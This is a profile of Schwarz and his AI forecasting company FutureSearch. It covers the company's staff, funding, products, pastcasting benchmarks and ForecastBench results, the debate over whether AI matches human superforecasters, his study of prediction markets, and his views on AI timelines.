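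In his first post about the company, Alexander had also asked why anyone should trust FutureSearch's forecasts over a competitor's. He preferred an idea adapted from Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. A user would pay a small sum to open a market on a question, several competing bots would bet on it within seconds, and the user would see the resulting price. Schwarz hears similar proposals from would-be founders and tells them it is an inefficient way to produce a good forecast. He says people won't do research unless they might profit from it, but an AI will do it when asked. Schwarz may be right about accuracy, but Alexander's argument was mainly that users could trust a market more, because they could see which bots had made money without taking any company's word for it.

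Finding people who wanted forecasts was also a problem. Late in 2023 Schwarz showed the forecaster to dozens of people, including middle and senior managers at many kinds of businesses. He was shocked that they couldn't think what to ask it, even though they spent their days making decisions that depended on the future. He had seen much the same indifference to forecasts made by Google's employees and Metaculus's users, so having an AI make the forecasts hadn't solved the problem.

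### The team

FutureSearch hired heavily from Metaculus. In May 2026 its website listed twelve people, seven of whom, including Schwarz, had worked at Metaculus. By November it listed ten, six of them from Metaculus.

Peter Mühlbacher leads research. He is a mathematician who had been a research scientist at Metaculus and a risk analyst at a bank. Nikos Bosse, a research engineer, wrote his doctorate on forecasting infectious diseases and evaluating forecasts. Callum McMahon and Rafael Poyiadzi came from machine-learning jobs at the drug company GSK. Christoph Sträter is a physicist who had co-founded a computer-vision startup and done AI safety research.

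Daniel Hnyk runs engineering, as he did at Metaculus, where Jack Wildman was a senior software engineer. Tom Liptay is director of forecasting, the title he held at Metaculus. He is a superforecaster from Tetlock's original project and a former chief financial officer of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of it. McKenna Meyer, the chief of staff, managed the programme around Google's internal prediction market, which FutureSearch says Google's behavioural economics team ran.

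These people had mostly worked on writing questions, scoring forecasts and running a forecasting site's software. Few had made careers in building language models, but their experience suited FutureSearch because it planned to build on other firms' models.

The November list doesn't include Phillips, and neither does Exa's *FutureSearch Executives* (2026), a machine-generated directory dated 19 November. These omissions don't show that he has left FutureSearch. The website seems to have already omitted him in May, and later that year The Transcript Desk transcribed an *AI in the AM* interview in which Schwarz still credited "FutureSearch co-founder Lawrence Phillips" with a recent idea.

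### Grants and investment

Good Ventures lists a $606,600 grant to FutureSearch in March 2024, before the company raised its seed round. The grant was for a free public benchmark to test how well language models forecast geopolitical events. Open Philanthropy, which had also supported Metaculus, recommended it as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. Good Ventures also lists an undated $356,000 grant for research on automating the writing of forecasting questions, which it calls a key bottleneck to wider use of forecasting tools. The two grants total $962,600.

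Varuna AI, Inc. reported in a securities filing that it had sold $5,794,991 of securities to investors, with the first sale on 20 November 2024. Lifeboat dates the same round to December, probably because American companies have 15 days after the first sale to file. FutureSearch still described the round as unannounced in a press release of April 2025.

Lifeboat names two investors in FutureSearch, Metaplanet Holdings and Polaris Ventures. Metaplanet is the investment firm of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds work on the dangers of AI. Another list of investors includes Macroscopic Ventures, which may be a newer name for Polaris.

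The round was small by the standards of AI companies. Schwarz said a seed-stage startup like his doesn't train "$50 million pretrained models". FutureSearch uses models trained by the big laboratories, which it can train further or combine into teams of agents. Much of its progress therefore depends on those laboratories, which can also improve their own models' forecasting.

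## Chief executive of FutureSearch: its work and his public positions

Schwarz still runs FutureSearch. Exa's directory listed him as co-founder and chief executive on 19 November 2026, and FutureSearch's undated team page also gives him those titles. The business has changed a lot since its first year.

### From research reports to a public product

Schwarz told The Transcript Desk that FutureSearch first forecast the future of AI with people, then with people and AI together, and now mostly with AI alone. Two undated descriptions of the company fit this account. Built In, a technology careers site, said FutureSearch offered research by "elite human forecasters" who used its in-house AI, and Schwarz's speaker page for The AI Conference called it a web research platform. The Exa directory describes it as an AI forecasting platform that also does research for leading AI laboratories.

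In 2024 FutureSearch estimated how much of OpenAI's revenue came from consumers, large companies, and programmers who pay to use the models in their own software. No public report gave this breakdown, so FutureSearch pieced it together from dozens of leaks, rumours and other clues. Schwarz calls this "nowcasting" because it deals with uncertainty about the present. He thinks the breakdown was the first correct one and that press reports had it badly wrong.

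The next year the company contributed forecasts to AI 2027, a widely read scenario in which AI speeds up its own development. It modelled how quickly progress would accelerate once AI could match the best programmers, and then the best AI researchers.

FutureSearch's early trouble with research led it to build Deep Research Bench, which measures how well AI agents find facts on the web. The test has 169 tasks with known answers and a large store of saved web pages for each. Schwarz wanted to know whether using more computing on a question gives a better answer. In the June 2026 results FutureSearch published, the effect depended on the model. Claude Opus 4.6, which came first, improved from 0.514 at low effort to 0.553 at high effort, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 0.498 to 0.479.

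The company also forecasts stocks under the name Stockfisher. Sources disagree about the year Stockfisher launched, but Schwarz says FutureSearch published stock rankings in August 2025, based on simple models of each company's finances. Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten that the company claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. The portfolio was market-neutral, meaning it balanced bets that some stocks would rise against bets that others would fall, so the effects of a general boom or crash would roughly cancel out.

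Alexander acknowledged that this could be luck. Schwarz said the portfolio looked "extremely good" after ten months, but that this proved only that one method had worked ten months earlier. Even a long list of successful picks can result from one lucky guess, for example if the rankings happened to favour a single industry that did well.

By July 2026 anyone could buy a forecast from FutureSearch, and new users got $20 of free credit. Alexander knew of no other AI forecaster of this standard that was open to the public. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presented probabilities and rationales from FutureSearch and two rivals, Mantic and Preseen, alongside human experts' forecasts.

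### A forecast about the common cold

FutureSearch let Alexander try the product for his July post. Some Silicon Valley philanthropists had recently started a project to end respiratory infections, and he asked it how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040.

The software divided the research among subagents, separate AI agents that each look into part of a question. After two minutes it had started three subagents and read 16 websites, and was checking whether homes could widely adopt a new standard for cleaning indoor air. After five minutes it gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources. The forecast cost Alexander $8 in credits.

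According to the rationale, the project would have to overcome several obstacles. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and 50 years of vaccine research had failed to stop them. The project expected to need at least five to seven years to bring anything to market, and its budget of under $500 million was probably far too small. People might not bother to use a nasal spray regularly to prevent a mild illness. The United States also doesn't routinely count colds, so even a 50% fall would be hard to prove.

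That last obstacle affects how a reader should use the forecast. Suppose there is a 10% chance that colds halve, and a 70% chance that anyone could verify it if they did. The question would then have a 7% chance of resolving "yes", but a reader who only wants to know whether colds will halve should use 10%. Without the rationale, a reader couldn't tell that the 7% also reflects the difficulty of measuring colds.

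Preseen's forecaster estimated 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how she read the ambiguous wording. The agreement is encouraging, but all three may have relied on the same evidence and assumptions, and nobody can score the forecasts until 2040.

Schwarz says a forecast costs about a dollar or two, though it can cost much more. Alexander paid at least four times that, and his estimate that $20 buys about four questions implies $5 each. Schwarz explained his figure by citing the prices of the underlying language models, so he may have meant the company's costs rather than what customers pay. Alexander estimates that hiring human superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars.

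Phillips had argued that a large, consistent collection of forecasts could serve as a model of the world, and that by early 2026 language models had become good enough to build one. In mid-2026 FutureSearch began using its earlier forecasts to try to improve new ones. Schwarz said preliminary results suggested that this worked, but gave no figures.

He had just seen how such a forecasting model can fail. When the US government restricted access to Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's leading models, he spent 12 to 16 hours using 33 smaller forecasts to predict what would happen next. Almost all of them assumed that Americans would get access back before foreigners did, but everyone got it back at the same time. Because the forecasts shared this mistaken assumption, their errors did not cancel out the way independent errors tend to.

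### Testing forecasts on the past

Ordinary forecasting contests are too slow for AI companies, because by the time a year-long tournament ends, developers have usually replaced the winning AI forecaster. FutureSearch therefore relies mainly on pastcasting, which tests an AI forecaster on events that have already happened, giving it only information from before they happened.

For this to work, both the language model's training data and the web pages it reads must predate the outcome. FutureSearch's search tool, RetroSearch, runs a live web search, removes every result for which the company has no saved copy, and shows the agent only the saved pages. If the question is whether a bill passed between May and July, the agent can read what people thought of its chances in May but not the report of the vote.

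*Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025), which Schwarz co-authored, introduced the company's first set of such questions. A second version followed in April 2026, with 1,417 questions and 15 million saved documents. It can detect a difference in Brier score of 0.004, according to *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026). If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who always says 64% will score worse than one who says 70% by about that much.

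The researchers also compared the reasoning of FutureSearch's own forecaster with that of an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6. Schwarz says the leading models still misread people's motives. For example, a model asked whether a bill will pass may overlook that the president needs it to save face before a conference.

On the second version, FutureSearch's forecaster scored 0.119 and the Opus 4.6 agent scored 0.130. On the third, which has 2,386 questions, the company's best system scored 0.116 and the newer Claude Opus 5 scored 0.120. The questions differ, so the gaps aren't strictly comparable, but FutureSearch's lead over the best ordinary model seems to have shrunk. The company's system also combines several agents' forecasts, including some from Opus 5. Epoch AI's *BTF-3*, an outside summary of the results, omits FutureSearch's system because it isn't a single model.

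Opus 5 could have had an unfair advantage, because its training data ran to May 2026 and the questions date from late April and May. FutureSearch tested it on five surprising events from May, such as the winner of the Kentucky Derby, and it got none right. It also made fewer near-certain forecasts than most of its competitors, whereas a model that had seen the answers would probably have made more. The company found no sign of leaked outcomes, but it couldn't rule out that more recent knowledge of the news had helped the model search better.

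FutureSearch ran these checks on its own benchmark, but it has published the questions so others can examine them. The rankings include no human forecasters, so they can't show whether any AI is as good as a superforecaster.

### Has AI reached superforecaster level?

In July 2025, Schwarz said that AI alone still fell short, but that people and AI together already beat people alone, according to The Futurists' *Machine Forecasting* (2025). A year later he said that AI had become superhuman at forecasting, and that most of the change had come in the previous six months. He gave three kinds of evidence but stressed that none was "very credible on its own".

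ForecastBench is a continuing test of AI forecasters on hundreds of unresolved questions. Several AI systems, including FutureSearch's, rose above the median of a group of superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reached a similar conclusion in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. By November 2026 FutureSearch's best entry was 19th of 506. It scored 67.6 points and the leader scored 69.5, on a scale where 50 is an uninformed forecast and 100 is a perfect one.

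Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the conclusion. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has as much commercial interest in the question as Schwarz does. It argues that AI forecasters rely on market prices and so overreact when markets do. It also says that no language model has equalled its forecasters in its work for clients, though it admits the sample is small, and cites Metaculus's finding that professionals led the bots "by a large margin". That was true in 2025, when the gap reached 20 points per question, but Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results* put it at 1.25 points in spring 2026, too small to be statistically significant.

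Schwarz's second kind of evidence was Metaculus's tournaments, in which several AI systems had beaten the site's community prediction. The third was trading with real money. FutureSearch has made hundreds of trades on the betting sites Polymarket and Kalshi, choosing busy markets on geopolitics about once a week. If it can profit from these trades, its forecasts must contain information that the market price lacks. But he said the company's returns "fluctuate wildly", and that most AIs making money on Polymarket do so by exploiting price differences or reacting to news a little faster than everyone else, not by forecasting.

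Schwarz sells AI forecasts, and in the same interview he urged listeners to try his product. He has also signed confidentiality agreements with several leading AI laboratories and declined to compare their work on forecasting. FutureSearch does not disclose how its best forecaster works, so outsiders can judge it only by its results.

Alexander's view in July was more cautious than the title of his post, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. He thought the best people and the best bots were too close to tell apart. If he had to guess, he would say the bots were very slightly better in finance and the people very slightly better at everything else. In the spring Metaculus Cup, a contest open to both, people took the top two places and Preseen's bot came third. Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer contest.

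A bot did win it, and AFP reported in October 2026 that AI systems had taken the top two places. Neither was FutureSearch's. By the company's own account, its system beat the third-placed human but not the top two humans, so it finished fifth at best. In a summer contest on financial markets, it beat every human but one.

A year before he wrote *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, doubted that language models could compete with the best human forecasters. In it, he says he now thinks they are close, mainly because an AI can do a week of human research in half an hour. He still compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

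*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) provides a more direct test, comparing a team of ten Metaculus professionals with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie, but four of them beat every bot when ranked individually. FutureSearch's bot came second of 284 in that season's bot tournament, so those four presumably beat it too.

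FutureSearch came first in three of eleven two-week Metaculus bot contests between June and October 2026, and its worst result was 17th of 407. It is clearly among the best AI forecasters. The results since July support Schwarz's broader claim that AI now competes with superforecasters, but they don't show that his company's system is better than the best people.

They also come mostly from questions that resolve within months. One of the best forecasters Schwarz has worked with said that FutureSearch would beat him on ordinary near-term questions, but that he would have a huge edge in a world transformed by AI. Schwarz expects AI to catch up there too, but admits that this is hard to test.

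Recent experience gives the doubter some support. Alexander wrote in November that top forecasters, both human and AI, had in early summer given AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics during 2026, and it did so in September. In July he had rejected FutureSearch's forecast of a 1% chance of a US-China treaty to slow down AI, a goal his movement was spending heavily on. He thought the question was too different from any that AI forecasters had been tested on, though he admitted it looked bad to reject the first forecast that challenged him.

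### His study of public prediction markets

Schwarz had spent years hoping that prediction markets would grow large enough to inform the public. In 2007 the economist Kenneth Arrow, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and other scholars argued that such markets could greatly improve decisions in government and business. By 2026 people were trading billions of dollars a month on Polymarket and Kalshi, and in his essay for Asterisk, Schwarz examined what the public gained from this trading.

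He started with about 194,000 markets, nearly all from January 2024 to early March 2026. He removed those on subjects he considered never useful, such as sport, cryptocurrency prices and celebrities, which left 13,500. He then used FutureSearch's tools to pick out markets that could help people monitor risks, interpret news, plan for changes in policy, check leaders' claims or learn something new. That left 6,797, or about 3.5% of the original.

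Even many of these markets provided little information. In markets for interpreting news, 85% of the money was on US interest rates, which economists and financial markets already forecast. Markets on wars and other risks were the most useful, but they rarely gave early warning, because a story has to be big before it attracts enough traders. Small markets could be badly wrong. In 2021, one on German COVID-19 cases gave a 3% chance of a surge a week before the Omicron variant arrived and caused one.

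Trading in the useful markets peaked at $534 million a month around the 2024 US election and had fallen to about $466 million by early 2026. Trading in the median market fell proportionally more, from $81,000 to $42,000. Accuracy stopped improving in early 2025.

In theory, more money should attract better-informed traders and make prices more accurate. Schwarz found a statistically significant link between money and accuracy only in markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of his sample. He suggests that popular subjects may attract badly informed traders, or that a few people may be betting thousands of dollars each, so a market with a lot of money can still have few traders.

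The study depends heavily on his judgement. He decided which subjects were useful, leaving out elections, and adjusted the criteria until he was satisfied with how the software sorted the markets. He told Collier that the results confirmed what he already believed. He also thinks Metaculus is more accurate than the betting sites, but couldn't prove it because the betting sites' questions are easier. He ends the essay by predicting that people will soon want to ask only Claude about the future, a prediction that suits his business of selling AI forecasts.

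Schwarz told The Transcript Desk that five or ten years earlier he had strongly predicted that large, visible prediction markets would make people wiser and lead to better decisions in government. He said events had "totally falsified" this, but added that habits may just need longer to change, since the markets have been making headlines for only about a year. He is pleased that newspapers now print probabilities in headlines, and he advises Polymarket and Kalshi to write better questions.

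### AI timelines and slowing down

Schwarz said in mid-2026 that something like superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would probably arrive around 2031. The estimate came from FutureSearch's work for AI 2027, and he said it had stayed roughly stable since. He was "unhappy to report" that the scenario looked broadly right. He thought the most important factor was how much AI was helping the laboratories' own researchers. He had publicly predicted that Anthropic would pull ahead because its staff made the best use of their own models, and he thought this prediction had proved correct, though he acknowledged that it was a single example.

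Schwarz wants to slow AI development, with more money for safety research and more work on policy, so that people have time to make good decisions about it. He hopes AI forecasters can help with those decisions. He thinks that if chatbots became better at forecasting and more honest about uncertainty, ordinary conversations with them could make people more reasonable in a way that prediction markets haven't.

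His work may also help the laboratories he wants to slow down. He recommends testing their models with forecasting questions, because experts are running out of problems that have known answers but that the models can't solve. Questions about the future provide an endless supply, since anyone can learn the answers by waiting. Laboratories could also train on these questions, which would make their models more capable.

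Schwarz doesn't expect wiser chatbots to change public life before artificial general intelligence arrives. He said he was "racing to make AI forecasting useful and helpful", because otherwise AI would get away from everyone and much of his work wouldn't matter.
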